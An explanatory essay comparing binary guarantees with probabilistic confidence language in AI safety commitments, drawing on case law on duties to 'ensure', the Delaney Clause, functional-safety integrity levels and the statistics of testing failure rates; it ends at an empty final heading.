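# Binary Guarantees and Probabilistic Confidence Language in AI Safety Commitments

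## What a safety commitment promises

A safety commitment is a promise by a company, government or other body to prevent a harm or keep it unlikely. Contracts, statutes, treaties and engineering standards contain many such promises. The best-known examples in artificial intelligence are frontier safety frameworks, the published policies that describe how AI companies will assess and manage catastrophic risk from their most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, covers twelve companies that have published a framework.

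Some commitments are binary guarantees, which the speaker either keeps or breaks, such as "this will not happen" or "we will do X before Y". Others state a level of risk, and sometimes also how confident the speaker is that the true risk is below it. The choice affects what counts as a breach and who has to prove one, and can affect who pays after an accident.

### Five wordings for one hazard

Suppose that a company offers a chat model capable of helping someone make a nerve agent. The company has trained the model to refuse requests for this kind of help and added a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. A cleverly phrased request could still get a dangerous answer past both safeguards. The company could word its safety commitment in five ways.

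1. The flat promise: "A dangerous answer will not get through."
2. The promise to ensure: "We will ensure that no dangerous answer gets through."
3. The promise of reasonable care: "We will take reasonable care to stop dangerous answers."
4. The stated rate: "Fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to get a dangerous answer succeed."
5. The stated confidence: "We are 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeed."

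If a company guarantees that its model will never give a dangerous answer, a single such answer breaks the guarantee, however hard the company tried to prevent it. But nobody can show that the company has kept the guarantee while the model remains in use, because the next attempt to get a dangerous answer may succeed even if a million earlier ones failed.

The promise to ensure sounds at least as strong, and in ordinary English one dangerous answer would break it too, but judges do not always read it that way. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, concluded that a state required to "ensure" that the seabed-mining contractors it sponsors obey the rules owes its best possible efforts, so a contractor's violation does not by itself put the state in breach. That duty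 concerned somebody else's behaviour. A company speaking about its own product could probably not make the same argument as easily, but whether one dangerous answer breaks its promise still depends on who reads it.

Reasonable care is the standard of negligence law: what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation. A company breaks a promise of reasonable care through its own conduct, and a dangerous answer from its model is not enough to show a breach. An internal message could show one if it revealed that managers knew the filter had stopped working and did nothing for a week. The message would be just as damning if no user had noticed the failure. What counts as reasonable can also change. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea made this point about due diligence, a close relative of reasonable care in international law, when it observed that measures diligent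 enough today may fall short tomorrow in light of new knowledge, and that riskier activities call for more diligence.

A promise that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts will produce a dangerous answer can be read in two ways. It may be a count over a fixed set of attempts, such as all those made in one quarter, in which case 12 successes in 10,000 attempts break it. More often it describes an underlying tendency of the system, and any count is only evidence of that tendency. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a run of 1,000 independent attempts would still produce at least one success about 63% of the time, so a single dangerous answer is very weak evidence against the promise. Five or more would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 such runs, and would be a good reason to disbelieve the company. Under either reading, 999 dangerous answers a month are consistent with the promise if users make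 a million attempts a month. The promise also leaves open whose attempts count. Trained chemists and teenagers will not succeed equally often, and once somebody posts a working trick online, the old rate no longer applies.

No single observation of the model can show that the company's statement of 95% confidence was false. If the rate turns out to be 1 in 100, the company can reply that it had allowed a 5% chance of being wrong. Proof that the company did not hold this confidence when it made the statement, or had no good grounds for it, would show that it broke the commitment. Undisclosed bad test results would be such proof. A long record of statements can also be evidence against a company. If its 95% confidence is honest and well judged, it should be wrong about once in twenty independent statements, and it has less than a 2% chance of being wrong four or more times. Few companies make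 enough comparable statements for this check.

### The parts of a commitment

Any such commitment has six parts: the verb, the outcome or act promised, the threshold, the confidence, the person who decides whether the speaker has kept the promise, and the consequence of failure. A drafter can leave several of these blank. All five wordings above leave out the last two, a common omission that matters more than it seems to.

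In its framework, which METR reproduces, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy models that reach its "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. This looks like a binary guarantee because the verb is firm and outsiders can observe whether a model is deployed. But its force depends on the word "sufficiently", which is not defined numerically, and on who applies it. If OpenAI alone judges what is sufficient, outsiders may see a deployment and still be unable to show that it broke the commitment.

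The verb in a commitment determines what kind of duty the speaker takes on. Lawyers distinguish an obligation of result, a duty to achieve an outcome, from an obligation of conduct, a duty to make a proper effort towards it. The UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for international commercial contracts, make this distinction in an article reprinted in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, which requires a party that owes best efforts to do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in its place. A flat promise corresponds to an obligation of result, and a promise of reasonable care corresponds to an obligation of conduct.

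For doubtful cases, the next article of the Principles, also on UNILEX, lists factors to weigh: how the contract expresses the duty, the price and other terms, how much risk achieving the result normally involves, and how far the other party can influence performance. A published company policy is usually not a contract, but these factors are a fair guide to interpreting the promise to "ensure". The word suggests a promise of a result. However, it is difficult to make a model refuse every dangerous request, and the people trying to get past the safeguards are the users themselves. Both facts suggest a promise about conduct.

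Statutes and standards also use terms that require more than ordinary care but less than a guarantee. "Reasonable assurance" means strong but not complete confidence that a product or process meets a requirement. Under the British standard "so far as is reasonably practicable", a firm must keep reducing risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

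A safety commitment can promise an outcome or an act, and a promise to act can be binary even where nobody could honestly promise the outcome. The International Court of Justice relied on this difference in its advisory opinion on climate change, which the United Nations published in 2025. Under the Paris Agreement, each state must submit a national climate plan every five years. The Court classed this as an obligation of result, so a state that files no plan is in breach. Carrying out the plan is an obligation of conduct, which requires best efforts and is "not a guarantee". An AI company can likewise make a binary promise to act. If it says "We will test the safeguards before release and publish the results by 1 June", it promises nothing about nerve agents, but anyone can check on 2 June whether it kept its word.

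A company could keep that promise by running a worthless test. The Court faced the same problem and held that filing a plan is not enough, because the plan's content counts towards compliance too. It also warned that the distinction between duties of result and duties of conduct is not strict, and that neither kind is automatically more demanding.

### Thresholds: risk and its stand-ins

Most of the literature on AI safety defines risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which an activity is not acceptable. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, takes its model from aviation, where regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A threshold applies to residual risk, the risk that remains after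 safeguards are in place. A flat promise that a harm will not occur amounts to a claim that residual risk is zero.

By this definition, the stated rate is only half a threshold. It limits how often attempts succeed but not how harmful each success is, so a half-useful hint and a complete recipe each count as one success. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a practical test of whether a threshold is specific enough: several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed it.

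Company frameworks mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are stated abilities of a model that trigger further safeguards. METR found them in nine of the twelve policies it compared, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still describes the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in these terms. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry, for example, is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The 2021 baseline is part of the threshold. If a company instead counted only marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what other available systems already pose, its estimate would shrink whenever a competitor released something equally dangerous.

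Companies reasonably base thresholds on capabilities because a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Estimating risk requires estimating how many people would try to misuse the model, how competent they are and what else would stop them, with hardly any history to draw on. The drawback is that a capability threshold does not show how much harm the company is prepared to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 16% for setting a risk tolerance. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not explicitly tie its capability thresholds to that definition or give a maximum probability.

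### Low risk and high confidence

Risk is a property of the system and the people using it, while the confidence level is how strongly the evidence supports a claim about that risk. People often confuse a low risk with high confidence that the risk is low, partly because both can be expressed as percentages.

Suppose testers make 100,000 varied attempts to get past one set of safeguards and succeed 50 times, a rate of 1 in 2,000. They make 10 attempts on a second set and never succeed. The second set has the better score, but the testers know almost nothing about how often it fails, because safeguards that fail 1 time in 10 would still block all 10 attempts about 35% of the time. They can be very confident that the first set's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, since a rate that high would have produced about 100 successes. This confidence applies only to attempts like the ones they made.

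*Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) defines a dependability case as reasoning and evidence that support a claim about a system at a particular level of confidence. The more familiar term, safety case, refers to a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that safety claims can rarely be made with certainty, and that much of the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge.

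How much the doubt matters depends on how bad things are if the claim is wrong. Strigini (2023), in slides for a workshop, considers an argument that the chance of an accident per flight is at most 1 in a million, where the argument itself has a 90% chance of being correct. Write c for the chance that the argument is correct, q for the highest risk if it is, and h for the risk if it is not. The risk that a passenger should reckon with is then at most

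c × q + (1 − c) × h.

However, h is typically unknown. If it is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the figure in the argument, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. An argument for a risk of 1 in a billion, with the same 10% doubt, would leave the total almost unchanged.

The same calculation applies to the chat model. Someone who accepts the company's 95%, but thinks the rate could be 1 in 10 if the company is wrong, should plan for a rate of up to about 6 in 1,000. A company therefore promises less when it states its confidence along with the rate than when it states the rate alone, even though it gives more information. If it states only the rate, the doubt remains but goes unreported.

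### Who decides, and on what proof

The company's own managers, an auditor, a regulator or a court must decide whether the company has kept its commitment. In court, the side that bears the burden of proof loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be for that side to win.

The UK Supreme Court, in *Pearce v Parole Board* (2023), quotes Lord Hoffmann on the burden of proof. When a legal rule requires proof of a fact, the law uses "a binary system in which the only values are zero and one", and if the party with the burden fails to prove the fact, it is treated as not having happened. Suppose the company has lost half its logs, and the other half leave it unclear whether the rate of dangerous answers exceeded 1 in 1,000. Whichever side bears the burden, the complainant or the company, loses.

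The kind of duty also affects what a complainant must prove. Under an obligation of result, the complainant generally has only to show that the result did not occur, and the other side must then plead some outside event beyond its control. Under an obligation of conduct, the complainant must prove a lack of effort, which usually means getting hold of the company's internal records.

In *Pearce*, the judges held that a board assessing how dangerous a prisoner would be if released could give weight to unproven allegations. They treated the assessment of future risk as an evaluation of all the material together. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release might likewise give weight to an unconfirmed incident report, unless its statute requires proven facts.

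According to the US Supreme Court in *Addington v. Texas* (Burger, 1979), a standard of proof sets how confident the factfinder should be, and so divides the risk of error between the parties. American law has three main levels. Most civil cases require only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Cases such as fraud or deportation require "clear and convincing" evidence, and criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. *Addington* concerned confining a mentally ill man as a danger to himself or others. The Court declined to require the criminal standard, partly because psychiatrists might never be able to prove a prediction of danger beyond reasonable doubt.

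A court's confidence is separate from a company's. If a civil judge found it just more likely than not that the company's tests justified its stated 95% confidence, the company would win.

Drafters most easily leave out the consequence of failure. In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Where a policy names no consequence, a breach damages the company's reputation and perhaps nothing else, unless a law imposes one. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so breaking their own policy can also mean breaking the law.

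## What the duty to ensure safety requires in law

Legislators have written "ensure" into safety laws for decades, but courts have rarely read it as a guarantee that nobody will come to harm. British criminal law comes close, because an employer that fails to achieve safety is in breach unless it can justify the failure. An American ban on cancer-causing food additives is the clearest example of a binary safety rule, and it does not use the word "ensure".

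### The British duty and its qualifier

Section 2(1) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires employers to "ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable", their employees' health, safety and welfare at work. Breaching this duty is a crime. The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from an older case about a coal mine.

Joseph Edwards, a colliery timberman, died when the side of an underground roadway fell on him. A fossilised tree had left a slippery face in the rock, and nobody had propped or lined that stretch. The legal charity CASCAIDr's case summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 placed an absolute duty on mine owners to make the roof and sides of such roadways secure. An owner could escape civil liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to avoid the breach.

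In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith said in the Court of Appeal that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner has a defence only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

The word "gross" tilts the test towards safety. Suppose that lining a roadway would cost £15,000 and avoid harm worth £10,000, assuming the harm could be priced. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would not justify the lining. Under the *Edwards* test, the owner must still line the roadway unless a court considers a cost of one and a half times the benefit to be grossly excessive. Asquith gave no figure for where gross excess begins. An employer also cannot argue that it is unable to afford the work, since British courts apply the test without regard to its finances.

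In 2008, the House of Lords considered how the duty and its qualifier fit together, after a worker died in an accident with a dumper truck. According to CMS's *R v Chargot*, a law firm's account, the defendants argued that prosecutors should have to prove particular acts or omissions that broke the law. This would have been difficult because the exact cause of the accident was unknown. The Lords disagreed, and the employer's conviction stood. According to LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd* (2008), a summary from an association of criminal solicitors, the prosecution had only to prove that the defendants had not achieved the result that the Act describes. The defendants were then in breach unless they could show that they had done everything reasonably practicable, a burden that section 40 of the Act places on the defendant.

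The duty is therefore an obligation of result for the prosecutor, but it works more like an obligation of conduct for the defendant. The qualifier lets a careful employer avoid conviction, but an employer that cannot account for its precautions may be convicted over a death that nobody can fully explain.

### The European challenge

In 1989 the European Community adopted a directive on safety at work that contained no such qualifier. Article 5(1) gives employers a duty to "ensure the safety and health of workers" in every aspect of their work. The European Commission, which enforces European law against member states, concluded that the British wording did not meet this requirement. It complained formally in 1997 and sued the United Kingdom in 2005.

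The Commission accepted that no workplace can be free of risk. It conceded that an employer might assess a risk, find it tiny and take no precautions. But it argued that if an accident followed, the employer should be responsible, careless or not, unless Article 5(4) applied. That article covers "unusual and unforeseeable circumstances" beyond the employer's control and exceptional events that all due care could not have prevented. The British test gave employers a much broader defence and let them weigh the cost of precautions, although the directive's preamble warns against subordinating workers' safety to purely economic considerations.

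The United Kingdom replied that Article 5(1), despite its absolute wording, did not create a duty of result. Later articles set out what employers had to do, such as combating risks at source and adapting to technical progress. In its view, the directive let each country decide who should pay for accidents.

In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice first held that Article 5(1) states a general duty of safety without specifying any form of liability, so countries need not make employers liable regardless of fault. The Commission had pointed out that negotiators rejected a British and Irish request to put "reasonably practicable" into the directive. The Court thought this proved little, since the minutes showed that the two countries had wanted the phrase because their courts had to interpret written law literally, and an absolute duty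 would have caused problems there.

The Court then considered whether the qualifier weakened the duty itself, a separate question from who was liable after an accident. It did not fully answer that question. The Commission had admitted that employers need not eliminate all risk, so it had to explain what they did need to do, and the Court found its explanation not clear enough. The Commission also bore the burden of proof and could not rely on presumptions, and it lost because it had not established a breach.

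The ruling therefore settled that "ensure" in this directive does not by itself make employers liable for every accident. It left open whether the duty allows employers to weigh safety against cost as *Edwards* does. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, was less cautious. Its *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), published on the day of the judgment, said the Court had "upheld" the British phrase. Old Square Chambers' *Being Reasonable* (2020), a barrister's commentary, calls the judgment relatively terse. It adds that the Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had rejected strict liability but looked critically at the British test.

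The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2007) criticised the ruling, objecting that British case law significantly limited employers' duty and warning that the decision might encourage governments that wanted to cut back workers' rights. The British statute did at least require employers to justify themselves, but a qualifier copied into another country's law might not.

### States that must ensure that others obey

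In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) defined "ensure". It concluded that a state sponsoring a seabed-mining contractor owes only its best efforts, partly because the French and Spanish versions of the treaty use *veiller à* and *velar*, verbs that suggest keeping watch more than achieving something. The Chamber also explained why treaties so often use "ensure". International law does not normally attribute the conduct of private companies to a state. The Chamber reasoned that making the state liable for each of their violations would be unreasonable, but leaving it with no responsibility would be unsatisfactory, and a duty to ensure falls between the two.

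The sponsoring state must still adopt suitable laws, enforce them with some vigilance and monitor the operators. The Chamber also listed "direct obligations" that do not depend on the contractor's behaviour, including a duty to carry out environmental impact assessments. Compliance with these obligations is relevant to whether a state has been diligent. This helps anyone trying to prove a breach, because a missing assessment is much easier to show than a general lack of effort.

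The Tribunal has kept to this approach. In its 2015 opinion on fishing off West Africa, summarised in ITLOS's *Request for Advisory Opinion by SRFC*, it held that a state has a due diligence obligation to take the measures needed to ensure that fishing vessels flying its flag obey coastal states' laws. Its 2024 opinion on climate change applied the same standard to the duty to prevent marine pollution. University of Auckland's *International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea Advisory Opinion* notes that wealthier states must do more than poorer ones under this standard, but that a lack of means does not excuse postponing necessary measures. Complying with the Paris Agreement does not by itself satisfy the duty.

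### A ban without exceptions

The United States adopted a much stricter rule in 1958, amid public alarm about cancer. Congress decided that no food additive could "be deemed to be safe if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals. The provision is known as the Delaney Clause after Congressman James Delaney, who had objected when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed small amounts of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food. He thought the decision had opened a door to carcinogens that "should be slammed shut and locked." Congress passed a similar clause for colour additives in 1960.

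The clause sets a binary rule for what a regulator may do, but it does not guarantee that nobody will get cancer from food. Once the regulator finds that an additive causes cancer, it must not approve the additive. Scientists can use their judgment about whether a test was appropriate and what it showed. After they make the finding, the regulator cannot approve the additive even if the dose is tiny or the benefit is large.

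This ban became more restrictive as science improved. A ban on any amount can be enforced only against what laboratories can detect, and chemists learned to detect smaller and smaller traces. Toxicologists also tested more substances, with more sensitive methods. The cosmetics industry counted four known human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 in 1978, by which time more than 500 substances had caused cancer in animals. It claimed that a strict reading of the clause could threaten even vitamins C and D. The FDA found some ways around the clause. For instance, it decided that it could approve a dye containing a carcinogenic impurity if the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests, and a court agreed.

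In 1986 the FDA went further and approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, that had themselves caused cancer in animals. A scientific panel put a user's lifetime cancer risk at 1 in 19 billion at most for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million at most for Red No. 19. By comparison, eating one peanut every 250 days would carry a risk of 1 in 1 million if the peanuts contained the permitted level of a natural mould toxin. The FDA argued that the law should not apply to risks this small.

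In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit accepted the estimates but ruled against the FDA "with some reluctance". It acknowledged that the clause could make people less safe. A manufacturer that could not use a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of 1 in 20 million might switch to one with a 1 in 10 million risk of some other toxic effect. The FDA had also argued that a substance posing a trivial human risk did not "induce cancer" in the legal sense. The judges saw this as the same argument in a new form and rejected it too.

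The conflict became acute with pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could set limits for carcinogenic residues on raw crops, but the Delaney Clause applied if processing concentrated a residue above the raw-food limit. A pesticide could therefore be legal on fresh tomatoes but illegal in tomato paste. In 1988 the EPA announced that it would tolerate negligible risks in processed food as well. According to the GAO, Congress's auditor, the EPA generally took "negligible" to mean an added lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1 million or lower.

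In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit set aside the EPA's decision to keep four pesticides in use on this basis. The EPA had warned that strict enforcement could ban some pesticides while allowing others that posed a greater risk but did not concentrate during processing. The court replied that any change was up to Congress.

The Supreme Court let the ruling stand. The Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reported that at least 32 pesticides might face bans, and that former EPA head William Reilly feared more harmful products would replace some of them. The effects could also have spread to fresh produce, because the EPA had a policy of revoking a pesticide's approved residue limit for raw food if it could not get one for processed food.

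In 1996, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and set a single standard for raw and processed food: "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from total exposure. Regulators already applied a similar standard to other additives. The phrase still refers to "no harm", but it requires only reasonable certainty and leaves the EPA to decide what that means in numbers. For carcinogens, legislators expected the agency to accept negligible risks, which the Ninth Circuit had ruled it could not do on its own.

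### The case for a flat ban

Defenders of the clause worried more about who would decide which traces of a carcinogen were harmless than about proving that every trace was dangerous. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary when Congress extended the clause to dyes, testified that nobody knew how to set a safe dose, so regulators would have no reliable basis for using discretion. He said he would ask Congress for the authority if the science improved. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Opening the Door for Carcinogens* objected more bluntly to the EPA's 1988 policy. It complained that "negligible risk" gave broad discretion to a "highly politicized" agency, which had already used it to let farmers keep spraying two carcinogenic chemicals on fruit.

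The best argument for a binary rule, such as a flat ban, is that it gives lobbyists nothing to adjust. They can persuade an agency to revise a risk estimate or accept a slightly higher threshold, then come back the next year for a little more. Two federal agencies tried to read an exception into the Delaney Clause, but the courts stopped both, so it was elected legislators who decided to relax it for pesticides.

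However, some bargaining continued after the ban, over definitions such as what counts as an additive. The clause's effect also depended on the FDA applying it. The clause still covers food and colour additives, but a law review article by Shaheen recounts that the FDA banned the dye Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 and kept allowing it in food. Campaigners petitioned the agency in 2022, and it withdrew the approval in January 2025. The FDA explained that the dye causes cancer in male rats through a mechanism that does not occur in humans, but that the clause required a ban anyway.

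### What decides how a court reads "ensure"

Qualifiers such as "ample" and "reasonably" are the first thing to look for in a safety duty, because they give judges room to weigh how much safety the law requires. The US Clean Air Act requires some pollution limits to provide "an ample margin of safety", and the D.C. Circuit, citing the Supreme Court's Benzene decision, held that this allows acceptable risks. The Delaney Clause had no such qualifier, while a neighboring section required the FDA to consider many factors for every other hazard. The court later inferred from this contrast that Congress had meant to be rigid about cancer. Drafters of AI laws face the same choice of wording, and the EU AI Act often uses "ensure".

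A list of defences can be read as evidence that a duty is otherwise strict, or as evidence that it requires only proper care. The European Commission argued that because Article 5(4) allowed a few narrow excuses, the duty must be strict in all other cases. The European Court rejected that inference. The Seabed Disputes Chamber interpreted a treaty that exempts a sponsoring state from liability for damage if it has adopted "reasonably appropriate" laws and measures, and it used the exemption to work out what the duty required. If a drafter excuses everyone who took proper care, the duty is close to an obligation of conduct, however the main clause is worded.

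Penalties matter because it is harder to justify punishing someone who could not have done better. Britain told the European Court that criminal sanctions deter employers more than damages do, since employers can insure against damages. But Britain's criminal duty came with a defence. The Commission wanted responsibility without fault and would have allowed hardly any defence. The Delaney Clause could be stricter than either partly because it applied even when nobody was at fault. If an ingredient was found to cause cancer, the manufacturer lost permission to sell it, but the finding did not make the manufacturer guilty of a crime.

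Finally, it matters whether anyone could keep the promise. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body whose commentary the Chamber quoted, explained that due diligence is not meant to guarantee the total prevention of harm where that is impossible. A regulator, by contrast, can always refuse to approve a dye. Congress also seemed to think little would be lost by refusal in 1960, when Delaney remarked that colour additives had no value except "so-called eye appeal". The D.C. Circuit doubted that legislators would have been as willing to lose staple foods.

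An AI company's promise not to release any model that fails a named test is much like the Delaney Clause. Because the company controls the release, a court would have less reason to read the promise less strictly, and the parties would probably argue instead about what counts as failing.

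## How functional safety sets and tests failure rates

The 1996 pesticide law left regulators to decide how small a risk was small enough. Engineers who design emergency equipment answer the same question by setting a tolerable failure rate. Their field, functional safety, covers equipment that must work correctly to prevent an accident, such as a valve that must close when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The main international standard, IEC 61508, allows such a valve to fail sometimes, but the designer must set a tolerable failure rate and give grounds for believing that the valve does not exceed it.

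### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a tenfold range of failure rates. It measures failure in two ways, depending on how often the equipment has to act. A shutdown valve may sit idle for years, so the measure is the chance that it fails when needed. A manual from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs applies this measure to functions needed once a year or less. For functions needed more often, the measure is dangerous failures per hour. A reference chart from another manufacturer, PR electronics, gives the following bands.

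| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Chance of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A level applies to one safety function, not to a whole plant. Brown (2000), of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that under the standard, analysts study the hazards and their risks, then specify what each safety function must do and which level it must reach.

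A paper from the engineering company ABB estimates how often the rupture of a distillation column would cause a fire. One possible cause is a loss of cooling water, which the analysts expect about once in ten years. Five safeguards could still prevent the fire or limit the harm. The analysts assume that four of them (process design, the ordinary control system, alarms, and limits on who may enter the area) each fail 1 time in 10, and that the fifth, a pressure relief valve, fails 1 time in 100. Multiplying all the figures gives one fire in 10 million years. The other cause is a fault in the steam controls. In that case the analysts do not count the control system as a safeguard, because it cannot protect the plant from its own failure, and the estimate rises to one fire in a million years.

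If the plant's owner will tolerate such a fire from any one cause only once in 100 million years, fires from the steam fault must be made another 100 times rarer. The plant therefore needs an automatic shutdown that fails no more than 1 time in 100, which is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on what the owner will tolerate and on several rounded guesses. It also assumes that the layers fail independently. If one power cut would disable both the alarms and the control system, the analysts have counted the same protection twice. Multiplication is not the only accepted method. The standard's fifth part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), illustrates several, some without numbers, and leaves the choice to the industry and the circumstances. Carmakers use a related standard, ISO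 26262. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains that ISO 26262 rates each hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it, and how easily a driver could control it.

Aviation has the best-known threshold. American and European rules for large aircraft require any failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable", and official guidance puts this at about one in a billion per flight hour. The European guidance bases this figure on historical accident rates of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with aircraft systems causing about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the resulting rate of one in 10 million per flight hour equally among them. The threshold therefore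 applies to each type of failure, and the total risk for the aircraft may be a hundred times higher.

### Numbers for hardware, procedures for software

Valves and relays wear out or break, and manufacturers can measure how often by watching thousands of identical parts. In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software does not wear out. Its faults are design mistakes that are present from the first day, and each causes a failure only when a particular input triggers it. Failures can still look random because the inputs arrive unpredictably. Software's failure rate therefore depends on both the program and the inputs it receives.

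Functional safety standards call the first kind of failure random and the second systematic. IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. For systematic faults, it mainly prescribes practices such as design reviews, coding rules and types of testing, with more required at higher levels. When a supplier describes software as SIL 3, it mainly means that the developers followed the procedures for SIL 3. An auditor can check whether they did, but following the procedures does not prove that the program fails less than 1 time in 1,000.

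*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes another standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from how a program was developed, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, although it also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

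By this classification, an AI model's failures are systematic. Its weights do not wear out, and a phrasing that gets past its safeguards once will probably do so again. However, the prescribed procedures assume that developers can write down what each part of a program should do and check the code against it, and nobody writes a large model's behaviour line by line. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, note that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, which makes test results from real operation more important. Developers can calculate how strong a claim those results support.

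### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, testers need enough clean trials that a system as bad as p would have been unlikely to pass them all:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the smallest test that will do:

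n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 100, testers need 299 trials without a failure. For 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995. At this confidence level, the required number of failure-free trials is approximately three divided by the failure probability. If one trial fails, testers need 473 trials in total to support the 1 in 100 claim.

For aviation's rate of one failure per billion hours, the formula requires about 3 billion hours without a failure. One machine running day and night would need about 340,000 years. Ten thousand identical machines would need 34 years, and nobody could change the design during that time.

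As Zhao and colleagues explain, the 95% in this calculation means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean record this long would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit. That chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before testing. A company that says "we are 95% confident" could mean either, and the two can require very different amounts of testing.

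### The limits found in 1993

Butler and Finelli concluded that no feasible amount of testing could establish failure rates below about one in 10 million per hour, the range they called ultrareliability. They then considered two ways around the problem.

One was to extrapolate. As programmers test a program and fix its faults, its failure rate falls along a curve that might be projected into the future. In one experiment, a program that failed on 98% of inputs at the first recorded stage failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 five fixes later. Butler and Finelli extended the curves for six such programs to a failure rate of one in a billion ten-hour missions. Even if failure rates kept following those curves, finding the last fault that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

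The other was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, a system that runs once a second has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 100. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. When Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing would not confirm independence in a better system either, because two versions could share a fault serious enough to invalidate the claimed failure rate and still not fail together once in a century of testing.

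The same caution applies to AI companies that put a filter behind a model trained to refuse. If each safeguard misses 1 dangerous request in 100, the pair misses 1 in 10,000 only if the misses are independent. They may not be, since a request disguised well enough to get past the model may well get past the filter too.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone who starts with no useful knowledge of a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about even odds of running for another 1,000 without failing. Combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, allows stronger claims, but they thought it still could not validate ultrahigh dependability.

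Butler and Finelli saw two choices: accept a failure rate that tests can confirm, or stop trying to demonstrate the rate by experiment. They found neither "very appealing". Aviation kept its numerical failure-rate target for whole systems and relied on prescribed procedures for their software.

### Starting from what is already known

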